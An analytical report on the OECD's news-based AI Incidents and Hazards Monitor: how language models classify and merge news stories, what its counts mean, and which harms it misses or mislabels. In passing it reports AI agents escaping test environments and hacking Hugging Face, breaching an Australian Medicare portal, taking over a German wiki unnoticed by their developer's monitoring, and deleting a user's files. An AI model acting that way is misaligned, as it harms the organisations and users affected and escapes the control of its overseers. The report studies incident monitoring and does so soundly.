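# Limits and criticisms of the OECD's news-based monitor of AI incidents

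## How does the monitor turn news into incident counts, and what does the OECD say about its limits?

The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is a public online database of harms and dangers from artificial intelligence. Software compiles it from news articles supplied by the news service Event Registry. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, began the project's first phase in 2023, under the name AI Incidents Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its expert group on AI incidents started the monitor and is developing it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

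Researchers at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana helped build the monitor. Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues (2024), in *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence* ("The occurrence of incidents in the use of artificial intelligence"), describe it as fully automatic, which they consider an advantage over repositories edited by hand. They expect policymakers to use it as evidence for regulation and developers to use it to avoid known failures. They also list researchers, lawyers and public organisations as intended users.

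When the OECD announced the beta version, it said the monitor was meant to supply real-time evidence for AI policy decisions and to inform a common framework for reporting AI incidents, which would make records from different countries compatible. The second purpose helps explain why so much about AIM is provisional. The OECD's *AI Incidents* overview calls the monitor a "reality check" on the organisation's definitions and reporting framework, and adds that the monitor is not the final product.

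### What counts as an incident or a hazard

The definitions are younger than the monitor. They come from the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), which appeared in May of that year. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which at least one AI system leads to harm, whether directly or indirectly, because of how people developed or used it or because it malfunctioned. The harm must be of one of four kinds:

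- injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event in which an AI system could plausibly lead to one of these harms but has not yet done so. Two entries on the front page of the OECD's AIM in late October 2026 illustrate the difference. Barclays had announced about 5,000 job cuts and attributed them mainly to AI, and AIM recorded an incident on the ground that job losses harm communities. Goldman Sachs had forecast that AI could displace up to 9% of American workers over a decade, and AIM recorded a hazard. Neither is a malfunction or accident, as the word "incident" may suggest, but the broad terms "indirectly", "communities"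 and "plausibly" give a classifier considerable discretion.

### From news story to entry

The present pipeline dates from November 2024. To see how it works, suppose that a delivery robot in Ghent knocks down a cyclist on a Monday, the cyclist breaks a wrist, and three news outlets have covered the accident by Tuesday.

Event Registry groups articles about the same happening into a cluster, which it calls an event, and tags the cluster with concepts. AIM retrieves only the clusters with an AI-related tag, such as artificial intelligence, machine learning, generative AI, self-driving car or facial recognition. The three Ghent articles all describe the robot as autonomous, so their cluster gets a tag and AIM retrieves it. If the reporters had called the robot only a "delivery vehicle", AIM might have missed the story.

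Language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. At this stage they work from Event Registry's summary, not the articles. A small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, first filters out whatever seems to be neither an incident nor a hazard. A larger one, GPT-4o, then reclassifies what remains. About 1,000 AI-related events come in on an average day, and at most a few dozen become entries. The Ghent summary mentions both a robot and an injury, so it passes the first model, and the second labels it an incident.

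The same two-stage process then classifies each article from its text, and the cluster takes the most common label. In the Ghent case, a local paper and a national broadcaster report the cyclist's broken wrist, so the process labels their articles as incidents. A trade site uses the accident to warn about robots on pavements, so the process labels its article as a hazard. The cluster keeps its incident label by two to one. If two of the three outlets had published warnings like this, the label would have changed to "hazard", even though the injury was the same. A cluster is dropped as unrelated if none of its articles qualifies as an incident or a hazard. The OECD gives no rule for a tie.

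**Description.** Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in fields such as the type of harm, its severity, the people affected and the country. It works from three articles, each from a different outlet, which the software selects by the outlets' rankings in their own countries. The OECD does this to balance the popularity of outlets against fair geographical representation. The Ghent entry would show Belgium, physical injury and the general public. The model writes all this when the entry is first added, so if the cyclist died of complications a fortnight later, the entry would presumably still describe a broken wrist.

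**Merging.** The software then checks whether AIM already holds the same story. It converts the new summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of existing entries using cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two texts have much the same content. The software passes the ten closest entries to o3-mini, which checks whether any of them should be merged with the new one. For Ghent, the ten might include a robot collision in Antwerp from the previous spring. The model classifies this as a different accident, so Ghent gets its own entry.

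The pipeline runs daily on events that are one to four days old, and it adds new articles to an event for four days. A Thursday report that the city has suspended the robots therefore joins the entry for Monday's accident. A report three weeks later that prosecutors have charged the operator falls outside the window and goes into a new cluster. Unless the merging step catches the duplicate, the accident gets a second entry. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". Late coverage can also produce an incident entry of its own. For example, an OECD entry from 10 November 2026 about Australia's plan for an AI regulator counts as an incident because an OpenAI agent had breached a government website in June.

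Before November 2024, AIM used a classifier that Event Registry had trained for the purpose. According to the methodological note in the OECD's *Event Registry data*, this model was built on the older language model RoBERTa and classified single sentences by whether they expressed an AI incident involving two named entities, such as Tesla and its Autopilot. It also used a looser concept of AI that included even simple statistical credit scores. The OECD says it is re-annotating the older entries with the present method for consistency.

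### Changes that the published method leaves out

In early December 2026, the OECD still described the pipeline as it had in September 2025, although the monitor had changed in between. For each entry, a language model writes a short explanation of why the event counts as an incident or a hazard, and these explanations refer to classes that the published method does not list.

One of them, "Complementary Information", was already in use in OECD entries from March 2026. It covers updates on earlier incidents and responses to them. Another, "Beneficial Use", appears in the explanations by late October. Its meaning is clearest in an OECD entry about a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, where the class seems to be for AI that only counters some external harm and introduces no new harm. In November the model checked a Bulgarian story against all five classes in turn. The country's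 ombudsman had objected to automated reviews of disability decisions, and the model classified the story as a "hazard" because nobody had yet lost a payment.

OECD entries from the end of June show why a class like "Beneficial Use" was needed. AIM then listed as hazards a camera system that alerts lifeguards to possible drownings in German swimming pools and an app by Mexican students that identifies areas at risk of forest fire. The explanation for the app was that it "could plausibly lead to preventing" harm, which reverses the definition of a hazard. With a separate class, such stories no longer have to be listed as hazards. This also means that AIM probably counted hazards differently in November than in June, and the methodology page doesn't give the date of the change or the instructions that the models now follow. The page may be out of date about the models too, since all those it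 names came out in 2024 or early 2025.

### The size of the database

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026. More than a third of the entries were therefore hazards, which recorded no actual harm. By 5 December, the front page of the OECD's AIM showed about 19,660 incidents and hazards combined.

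| Date | Incidents and hazards together | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of August 2024 | 12,883 | Grobelnik and colleagues |
| 20 March 2026 | about 14,030 | OECD |
| Spring 2026 | 14,530 | Mengesha and colleagues |
| End of June 2026 | about 16,133 | OECD |
| 22 October 2026 | about 18,579 | OECD |
| 10 November 2026 | about 18,935 | OECD |
| 5 December 2026 | about 19,660 | OECD |

The monitor's total grew by about 5,630 entries in the 260 days from 20 March to 5 December, or roughly 22 a day. The methodology page gives the daily average as "around 10" in one place and 30 in another, and neither matches that rate.

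Between the end of August 2024 and 20 March 2026, the total rose by only about 1,150, when even ten new entries a day would have added more than 5,000. The most likely explanation is that the OECD removed or merged several thousand older entries as it applied the new method to them. If so, the total can fall even as new entries are added, because it depends on the rules in force and on how much of the archive, which goes back to 2014, the OECD has reprocessed.

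### The OECD's own caveats

The OECD has described AIM as incomplete since its launch, when it called media reports "only the tip of the iceberg". Its methodology page says that the entries are likely to be only a subset of all AI incidents and hazards worldwide, and calls them "a useful starting point" for building evidence. The OECD overview calls them a "small subset" and explains that AIM starts from the media because many other incidents never become public.

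The OECD states that it "does not independently verify the accuracy, completeness, or validity of third-party information" in AIM, so if a newspaper gets a story wrong, the entry will be wrong as well. The views in the articles belong to the outlets, and the OECD does not endorse an article or an incident by including it. The OECD also warns on AIM's front page that the information should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its member countries. A newspaper that writes "the OECD has found 19,660 AI incidents and hazards" is therefore claiming more than the OECD does.

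Most of these disclaimers concern the news outlets. The OECD says much less about mistakes its own software might add when classifying, summarising and merging the stories. It warns generally of "errors and omissions", admits the problem with late articles, and labels each summary and explanation as AI-generated. The methodology page gives no error rate for the current pipeline.

The OECD's most telling caveat is a recent change to the subtitle of AIM's front page. At the end of June 2026, the subtitle still described AIM as an "Automated monitor of incidents and hazards from public sources". By 22 October, the OECD had changed this to "Automated media discourse monitor of AI incidents and hazards". Both versions also include the word "Beta", three years after the project began.

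"Media discourse" describes the pipeline more accurately than "public sources", which could also include court rulings or regulators' decisions that the OECD plans to add. The software takes in clusters of articles and sorts them by what journalists have written. An entry is therefore good evidence that news outlets connected an AI system with some harm or danger, but weaker evidence that the harm occurred as described. The OECD is similarly careful in the title of its 2026 working paper on the data, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*.

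But the OECD has not applied the change consistently. Directly below the new subtitle, the front page still describes AIM as a tool that "documents AI incidents and hazards", and the methodology page still gives AIM's goal as tracking "actual AI incidents and hazards" in real time.

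## Which harms never reach the monitor?

AIM can record a harm only after a news outlet has reported it, and many harms are never reported. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. The losses compound, so a harm with a 50% chance of passing each filter has only a 1 in 64 chance of becoming an entry.

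Their example of a harm likely to pass is a fatal collision involving an autonomous vehicle, which a regulator then investigates. A harm likely to fail is a credit-scoring model penalising people from certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. The table shows each harm's chance of passing each stage of the funnel, given that it passed all the earlier ones. The percentages are invented.

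| Stage | What has to happen | Fatal crash | Unfair credit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and somebody can notice it | 99% | 30% |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises it as a failure of AI | 95% | 20% |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and the record survives | 99% | 50% |
| Disclosure | The record reaches somebody who reports it | 95% | 10% |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 95% | 50% |
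| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 98% | 90% |
| All six | | about 82% | about 0.14% |

A fatal crash leaves a body, a wreck and a police file, and everyone involved knows that no human was driving. The credit model produces only refusal letters, and an applicant who receives one cannot see that the neighbours were refused too and probably cannot afford a lawyer to find out. In Mengesha and colleagues' version, the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone has identified the pattern.

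Suppose there are ten such crashes and 1,000 such credit models. The database would hold about eight entries on crashes and one on credit scoring, so crashes would look like the bigger problem. Better software would barely help, because the OECD controls only the last two stages, capturing reports and applying the definition. If AIM did both perfectly, the 1,000 credit models would yield three entries instead of one.

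### Harms that nobody notices or connects with AI

AIM can miss nearly all the harms that occur in private conversations with chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for cases from 2025 in which chatbots in the United States had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or had failed to discourage it. After they removed duplicates and articles about general trends, three individual cases remained. They estimated that about 4 million such conversations took place in the country that year.

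The estimate is rough because the researchers extended OpenAI's figures to all chatbots. OpenAI had stated that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, and it had published figures on how often its models responded badly. The two totals also measure different things, since AIM's cases involve physical harm or a lawsuit, and presumably very few of the conversations led to either. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, there would still be 40,000 conversations, compared with three cases in AIM. Usually only the user sees such an exchange, and someone in a crisis is unlikely to think of it as an AI failure. If the user then deletes the chat, the record may be lost too.

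Attribution can also fail when the harm is obvious. A shop worker who loses shifts may blame the manager instead of the scheduling software. Mengesha and colleagues put cases of algorithmic bias in the middle of their scale because people can detect the harm, but it may take a lawsuit or an academic survey to reveal the part AI played.

### Incidents that companies and governments keep quiet

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported that the agent accessed public and non-public files. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), the company informed the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days later. The company said it had found no evidence of access to individual patients'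 records.

The public learned of the breach about two weeks after the agency did. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, covered the prime minister's remarks to reporters on 23 September and reported that OpenAI itself had not known about the breach for months. The government caused part of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) drew on emails and text messages that revealed "delays and worries in Canberra".

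There was no news story about the breach for those 97 days, so AIM could not have recorded it before late September. The delay also affects the date the breach is filed under. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a separate public database in which human editors review submissions, files the case under the day it happened, as its *Government of Australia* page shows. AIM dates its entries by news coverage, so its entry on Australia's planned AI regulator is dated November, not June.

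Two other OpenAI incidents from the same summer reached AIM by different routes. The company's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a law firm's briefing, dates OpenAI's report of this to 21 July, and the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) has the same date. That is when the news broke, but it doesn't establish how much earlier the hack happened.

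The other incident concerned DseWiki, a German programming site. Thousands of OpenAI agents took it over and posted more than 18,000 messages, according to the OECD's entry *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (6 September 2026). Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again* reports that OpenAI's own monitoring missed the takeover and that two independent researchers found two months of activity by searching the open web. This evidence had been public all along, but AIM searches news reports rather than the wider web.

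All three incidents eventually became public, so the number that never did cannot be estimated from them. But they show that a serious incident can stay out of AIM for months even when it involves one of the most closely watched companies in the world. AIM's coverage of deliberate misuse is probably worse. Mengesha and colleagues point out that attackers do not disclose their attacks and that failed attacks go unreported.

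### What journalists choose to cover

A disclosed harm still won't reach AIM if no journalist finds the story interesting. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) examined how this affects AIM's picture of American workers. On 1 August 2024, Ledford downloaded all 600 entries since January 2023 that AIM had assigned to the United States and that listed workers among those affected. These entries included 6,744 news reports, about 11 per entry.

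AIM had marked 35% of its entries on AI and American workers as future threats, meaning harm that had not happened yet, compared with 25% of entries in the whole database. A forecast of mass unemployment makes headlines more easily than software that cuts someone's hours. Ledford also searched the AIID, which then held 721 incidents, and found 57 in which AI had already contributed to harm or risk at work. A search for the word "scheduling" returned only six incidents.

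Ledford concludes that reliance on news risks overrepresenting some sectors and makes the evidence depend on reporters' framing. Entertainment is probably one of those sectors. In arts, entertainment and recreation, 70% of future threats listed workers among those affected, the highest share of any industry. The period also includes the 2023 Hollywood strikes, when writers and actors, who attract more press coverage than most workers, campaigned against studios' use of AI.

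This conclusion is only probable because Ledford had no independent count of harm at work to compare with AIM's. The data also come from the classifier that the OECD replaced in November 2024, so the percentages may have changed, although AIM still depends on news.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has argued that news-based monitoring misses technical incidents that cause no dramatic harm. These can be the most useful to engineers, who want to know about a fault before it injures someone.

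The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) includes some undramatic failures, but who suffered them seems to affect whether they are recorded. In one entry from November 2026, Anthropic's Claude deleted a year's worth of a University of Chicago law professor's lecture notes during a routine edit, though the files were later recoverable. An accountant in Leeds who lost a year of spreadsheets the same way would probably have complained to customer support, and no newspaper would have reported it.

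### Languages, countries and military uses

At the capture stage, AIM has to find the report and recognise it. The OECD reported that the classifier it used before November 2024 flagged nine in ten of the true incidents in a test (a recall of 90%). But this figure covers only text the software was given, and the older system was given English text. The OECD's note on that system refers to more than 150,000 English articles a day.

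The OECD doesn't state which languages the monitor now covers. Its current methodology page repeats the figure of 150,000 articles a day but drops the word "English". The coverage may have changed, or someone may just have shortened the sentence. *The Hidden Impact of Global Tech Economy*, a student blog and so a weak source, reports that Marko Grobelnik, one of the monitor's builders, spoke of a need to cover languages besides English.

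The entries suggest that this has happened, at least partly. Of 20 AIM entries dated 9 and 10 November 2026, three are from South Korea and one each from Serbia, Türkiye and Bulgaria. The Turkish one is about fraudsters in Kocaeli province who used AI to imitate the writing style of people whose WhatsApp accounts they had hacked. A local story like this most likely began in the Turkish press, although an English-language outlet could have picked it up.

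However, the language menu in AIM's search form listed only Arabic, English, French and German in late September 2026. Either the Korean and Turkish stories reached AIM through one of these languages, or the menu omits some languages that the software reads. The safest conclusion is that AIM now covers much more than the English-speaking countries, but that nobody outside the project can tell how well it covers any particular language.

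Coverage is uneven. Eight of the 20 November entries are from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and none is from Africa or Latin America. Two days are a very small sample, and AIM does have entries from both regions at other times. The country menu in the search form is stronger evidence. It lists about 130 places, including Viet Nam, Saint Lucia and the Holy See, but not Tanzania, Kazakhstan, Kosovo or the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If the menu includes only places with at least one entry, which would explain the odd selection, AIM had found no incidents or hazards in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a country of more than 100 million people.

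AI may still do harm in a country with no entries, because the number of entries depends partly on how hard anyone looks. This is easier to see in the AIID, where people find the articles. Mengesha and colleagues report that the AIID had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, and that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of them, or about 40 each. Most of these contributors submit articles they happen to come across, while some set up keyword alerts or use machine translation to search the foreign press. If one of them began to search Albanian-language news every week, the number of entries from Kosovo would soon rise, even if AI was doing no more harm there than before.

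In AIM, the equivalent of that contributor's effort is Event Registry's choice of outlets and how well it tags news in each language. The OECD's ranking of outlets by country cannot make up for Event Registry's thin coverage of a country's press, because the ranking affects only the description of events the software has already found.

The last filter, scope, probably removes fewer harms than the others because the OECD's definition is so broad. Military AI may be an important exception. According to the same student blog, Grobelnik said that the monitoring covers only civilian life and that its record of deaths therefore leaves out those caused by AI in war. The OECD's definition does not exclude military uses, so a reader relying on it alone would not expect this gap.

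### Could other sources fill the gaps?

Mengesha and colleagues still defend such databases. They argue that so much harm goes unreported that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. This is a fair defence of AIM as a partial record. When AIM holds several well-documented cases of a chatbot giving dangerous advice, a policymaker can learn of a problem they might otherwise have missed. But these lower bounds cannot be used to compare kinds of harm that had very different chances of being recorded in AIM, as in the example of the crashes and the credit models.

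The OECD's answer is to add other sources. When it launched the monitor, it argued for a central repository of all incidents, since reporting was voluntary in some jurisdictions and mandatory in others. In 2025 it published a common reporting framework, a standard set of fields for describing an AI incident. The monitor already uses some of these fields, such as the country, the industry and the people affected, so reports from other sources could in principle be listed alongside its entries.

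The monitor does not yet include open submissions, court rulings or decisions by supervisory authorities. In early December 2026, the OECD still described its submission process as "currently being developed" and listed the other two sources among its "next steps".

The planned open submissions would let a nurse or a software engineer report a failure without first having to interest a journalist, though the AIID's experience suggests that a small group of enthusiasts would supply most of the reports. Court rulings, another planned source, would bring in more cases of algorithmic bias, with better evidence than most news stories offer, but often years after the harm. None of the planned sources would do much to capture harms that nobody has detected.

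Laws that oblige companies to report incidents might seem a better solution, since they do not depend on anyone's interest or goodwill. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed these laws as they stood in May 2026 and found them narrow:

- **European Union.** Under the AI Act, providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of the general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" report to the EU's AI Office instead.
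- **California.** The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers only a handful of developers of the most advanced models. They must report catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control.
- **New York.** The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act is similarly narrow and applies from 2027.

They found no other jurisdiction that required reports of AI incidents specifically.

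Most of these reports will stay out of public view because the laws use them for other purposes. In the EU, a report is meant to prompt one authority to investigate one incident. The reports go to different parts of the EU system, and no body has a mandate to combine or publish them. The American laws do not require public disclosure either. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" also excludes many harms that, according to Mengesha and colleagues, common sense would call serious.

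A mandatory report can therefore pass the first four filters, in that an official has it on file, and still never reach AIM. The software finds incidents in newspapers, so it would detect this one only if the authority announced it or a journalist obtained the file.

Australia may soon have such a law too. The regulator it announced in November 2026 is to enforce rapid incident reporting and impose penalties. In the Medicare case, such a duty could have made a difference only after OpenAI noticed the breach, and AIM still could not have recorded the incident until the government told the press.

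## Do the entries record real, distinct harms caused by AI?

Many of them do. Others record a warning, a crime that failed, a harm that AIM already lists, or job losses in which AI may have played little part. Nobody has published an error rate for the current software, so the proportions are unknown. But entries can mislead in four different ways, and better software would fix only some of them:

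- The label is wrong, so an event counts as an incident although no harm occurred, or as a hazard although harm did.
- The label is right, but only because the definition is so broad.
- One event has several entries.
- The harm is real, but AI's part in it is doubtful.

### How accurate is the software?

The only published accuracy figures for AIM are for the classifier that the OECD replaced in November 2024. In the OECD's test, that classifier had a recall of 90% and a precision of 89%, meaning 89% of the examples it flagged were true AI incidents.

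These figures look better than they are, because 245 of the 339 test examples were true incidents. Software that simply flagged everything would have scored 72% for precision and 100% for recall. A more useful figure is the false-positive rate, the share of non-incidents that the classifier wrongly flagged. The OECD does not give it, but it follows from the other numbers:

1. The classifier found 90% of the 245 true incidents, or about 220.
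2. These made up 89% of everything it flagged, so it also flagged about 27 examples wrongly.
3. The test contained 94 non-incidents, and 27 out of 94 is about 29%.

True incidents are much rarer in the news than in the test. Suppose AIM analyses 1,000 AI-related events in a day, roughly its current number, and 1% of them are true incidents. The classifier would flag nine of the ten true incidents. It would also flag 29% of the other 990 events, or about 287, so only about 3% of its flags would be correct.

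The real error must have been far smaller, because 287 false entries a day would have added up to more than 100,000 a year, and the whole database held only 12,883 entries at the end of August 2024. The discrepancy arises mainly because the OECD deliberately chose non-incidents that resembled incidents. A story about Nvidia's quarterly profits is easier to reject than one about a Tesla that crashed with its Autopilot switched off. The OECD also reports micro-averages, which pool the results for different classes, so the scores for incidents alone may have differed. In addition, the old classifier judged individual sentences rather than whole events.

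But even a much lower false-positive rate can spoil a database when true cases are rare. The table keeps the other assumptions the same.

| False-positive rate | False flags a day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 287 | 3% |
| 1% | 10 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 90% |

The old software was worse at describing incidents than at finding them. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 57% for the type of harm and 76% for severity. Since each incident could have only one type and one severity, these scores amount to the share of labels that were correct. One of the four severity levels was "hazard", so a severity error could record a potential harm as an actual one, or the reverse. Such errors may have affected Ledford's figures on future threats to workers.

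The current language models are probably more accurate, but the OECD gives no scores for them on its methodology page or in the abstract of its January talk on the system at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (OECD, 2026).

Results from similar systems are encouraging. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that was also built by using a language model to find AI incidents in the news. It reports a precision of 90% and a recall of 76% for articles about specific events. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort incident reports into categories, and MIT states that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. However, neither result measures the performance of AIM's own models and instructions, and sorting known incidents is easier than finding ten incidents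 in a thousand news stories.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an outside check of AIM. The researchers needed a list of real incidents to compare with companies' filings to the American securities regulator. They used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to screen AIM's entries as of 8 September 2026 and drop those that did not report actual harm in which AI played a part. They then merged duplicates within AIM and between AIM and two human-edited databases. AIM contributed 6,129 incidents that the other two did not have.

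AIM had already listed 9,218 incidents in the spring, not counting hazards, so at least 3,000 had disappeared. By September the gap was probably closer to 5,000, if hazards still made up the same share of entries. Some of the missing entries were valid incidents that the other databases also held, so not all of them were errors. The real number of distinct incidents may be even lower than 6,129, because the researchers told the model to keep records separate when in doubt, to avoid erasing an incident through a wrong merger.

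### Wrong labels

The OECD's list for 5 December 2026 includes a romance scam in Miaoli, Taiwan, in which a fraudster used AI-generated photos to ask an 81-year-old man for money for a funeral. Bank staff and police recognised the images as fakes and stopped him from paying. AIM still labelled the case an incident because the AI had led to "an attempted harm". The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, so the case should have been labelled a hazard.

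The opposite mistake appears in an OECD entry from 9 November. According to its summary, hackers in Hyderabad were using AI agents to commit "significant financial fraud", and the police commissioner had warned banks about them. AIM labelled this a hazard on the grounds that no actual harm had occurred, which contradicts the summary.

These two examples show that such errors happen, but not how often. They partly cancel out in the totals, but that doesn't help a reader who wants to know whether the man in Miaoli lost his money.

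### Are warnings really hazards?

Three other entries from 4 and 5 December in the OECD's list raise a different problem, because each is a warning about AI that AIM recorded as a separate hazard. Bill Gates warned the US Congress that AI could destroy jobs and make large cyberattacks more likely. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, spoke about AI-enabled weapons and disinformation at a conference in Doha. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an investor in Anthropic, warned of human extinction.

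The defence is that hazards are supposed to concern the future. The OECD's definition requires only that the harm be plausible and sets no minimum probability. If Tallinn is right, this is the most serious hazard in the database. A monitor that recorded only harms that had already happened would also be useless as an early warning.

Under the OECD's definition of a hazard, the danger has to come from the development, use or malfunction of AI, and a speech is none of these. One way to test an entry is to ask whether cancelling the event would reduce the danger. If Bulgaria dropped its plan for automated reviews of disability decisions, nobody could lose a payment because of it, so the plan is a hazard in its own right. Cancelling Gates's speech would not have made AI any less dangerous. The hazard there is the general advance of AI, which needs only one entry however many people give speeches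 about it.

A more accurate model might not remove these entries, because the current one applies a loose reading of a broad definition. To remove them, the OECD would have to change the model's instructions. Zhang and colleagues offer one possible rule. They count an article as an event only if it identifies a main actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and a time or place, and they keep general discussions of risk separate.

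### One event, several entries

On 4 December 2026, AIM listed two hazards that its merging step should have combined, since both concern a single fall in the price of Bitcoin. The OECD titled them "AI and Quantum Computing Fears Trigger Bitcoin Market Crash" and "AI-Driven Cryptography Fears Trigger Bitcoin Sell-Off". In both, the price drops below $50,000 because investors fear that AI will break the cryptography that protects the currency.

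Four more of the 20 latest entries came at least partly from the same worry about encryption. They concerned a $10 million research fund, a decision by Google and Mozilla to drop an encryption standard, costly upgrades at banks, and security gaps at AI companies. These were separate news events, so AIM had reason to list them separately, but anyone who reads the total as a number of dangers will count the danger to encryption six times.

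Mengesha and colleagues narrowed a much longer list of matches in AIM to three American cases of chatbots and self-harm for 2025. AIM does not offer its data in bulk, so they downloaded filtered results, up to 100 at a time, and had a language model pick out the matches. Most of the matches were duplicates or composite stories, which are articles about a pattern, trend or warning instead of a single event. They ran the same search in the AIID.

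| Year | Matching entries in AIM | Individual cases in AIM | Matching entries in the AIID | Individual cases in the AIID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2025 | 77 | 3 | 12 | 6 |

Of AIM's 77 entries for 2025, 74 added no new case. The number of entries rose almost tenfold in a year, while the number of such cases that AIM had found rose from one to three.

Applying this ratio to the whole database would be misleading. A teenager's suicide and the lawsuit that follows can stay in the news for months, while a local WhatsApp scam may get one story and one entry. The researchers also do not state how many of the 74 were duplicates and how many were composite stories.

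AIM's four-day window probably explains many of the duplicates. Suppose a teenager dies in February after long conversations with a chatbot, the parents sue in August, and the company settles the following spring. Each development arrives as a new cluster, and the merging step has to match a summary about the settlement with one about the death. If AIM already holds dozens of entries about chatbots and suicide, the right one may not be among the ten that the software checks, so duplicates can make further duplicates more likely.

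Allmendinger and colleagues found that the date in the database fell a median of 117 days after the harm began, among incidents where both dates were available. They therefore treat later lawsuits, fines and investigations as part of the original incident.

AIM's newer class for updates, "Complementary Information", should do something similar, but the model does not always use it. On 4 December 2026, the OECD listed a new incident because the European Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. AIM already had an entry from July for the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which was probably one of the cases the Commission was preparing to investigate.

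Composite stories can also make harm look smaller than it is. Another entry from 4 December covers AI-enabled fraud across Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year. This entry and the one about the Chicago law professor who temporarily lost some lecture notes each add one to AIM's total.

### How much did AI have to do with it?

On 10 November 2026, AIM recorded an incident at the Australian airline Qantas. According to the OECD's summary, Qantas was to cut 850 corporate jobs and outsource the work to the consulting firm Accenture in India, as part of a plan to modernise its technology and integrate AI. The explanation for labelling this an incident was that AI "has directly led to a violation of labor rights through workforce reduction".

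The summary does not support this. Accenture's staff in India will take over the roles, so the jobs might have been cut even without AI. The cuts had been announced but apparently not yet made. Unions and politicians criticised the plan, but the summary mentions no breach of labour law.

The claim about AI became stronger at each step. As AIM's explanation describes it, the article attributed the cuts to the outsourcing agreement and to increased use of AI. In the title, AIM changed this to "AI-Driven Outsourcing", and in the explanation it described AI as directly responsible for a violation of rights. The original wording may have come from the company, which has a reason to present job cuts as modernisation. AIM has no step for checking such a claim, so a reporter's phrase can be recorded as a finding in an OECD database.

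Labelling an event an AI incident is easier to defend than claiming that AI explains the harm, because the OECD's definition requires only that AI lead "indirectly" to harm. This breadth is useful because a strict test of causation would exclude many of the harms that AIM already tends to miss. A shop worker who loses shifts to scheduling software, for example, could rarely prove that the software alone was responsible.

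However, the definition does not specify how much AI has to contribute. If AI replaced 20 of the 850 Qantas workers and outsourcing replaced the rest, the entry could look the same. AIM also applies "indirectly" unevenly. For example, Bitcoin investors lost money because of fears about AI, but AIM recorded only hazards because nobody had yet broken the encryption.

Allmendinger and colleagues used a more precise rule to classify companies' announcements of job cuts. They counted a cut as an AI harm only if AI did the work of the lost jobs or the cut was part of an "AI-first" reorganisation. They did not count a cut that merely freed money to invest in AI. The Qantas case might still have qualified under this rule, but the model's classification would have had to take into account who was going to do the work.

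Entries can also present allegations as facts. On 4 December, the OECD listed an incident in which US Commerce Department officials were accused of obstructing investigations into the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. The summary includes their denial, but the explanation treats the obstruction as having "already occurred". The case is also doubtful as an AI incident, because a chip on its own is not an AI system under the OECD's definition.

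A post on the AI Incident Database's blog suggests a partial remedy. It describes a language-model tool that rates the severity of incidents from structured information about the harm. This information leaves out the original reports' commentary, which had contributed to misclassifications. AIM's models read the articles, including any commentary.

Sometimes there is little evidence to check. Allmendinger and colleagues studied 3,828 incidents of malicious use from AIM and the two human-edited databases, and 1,706 of them had no named supplier or deployer of the AI. In a case like the one in Miaoli, the only evidence that AI was involved may be that a bank clerk and a police officer thought a photo looked artificial.

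### Would human editors do better?

The AIID's editors try to admit only discrete incidents, and the search for chatbot cases suggests that this helps. For 2025, the AIID had 12 matching entries, less than a sixth as many as AIM. Six of them were individual cases, twice as many as AIM had, although the AIID's six include suicidal thoughts as well as suicide and self-harm. The other six were three safety tests and three composite stories, so the AIID's editors also let through some entries that aren't discrete incidents.

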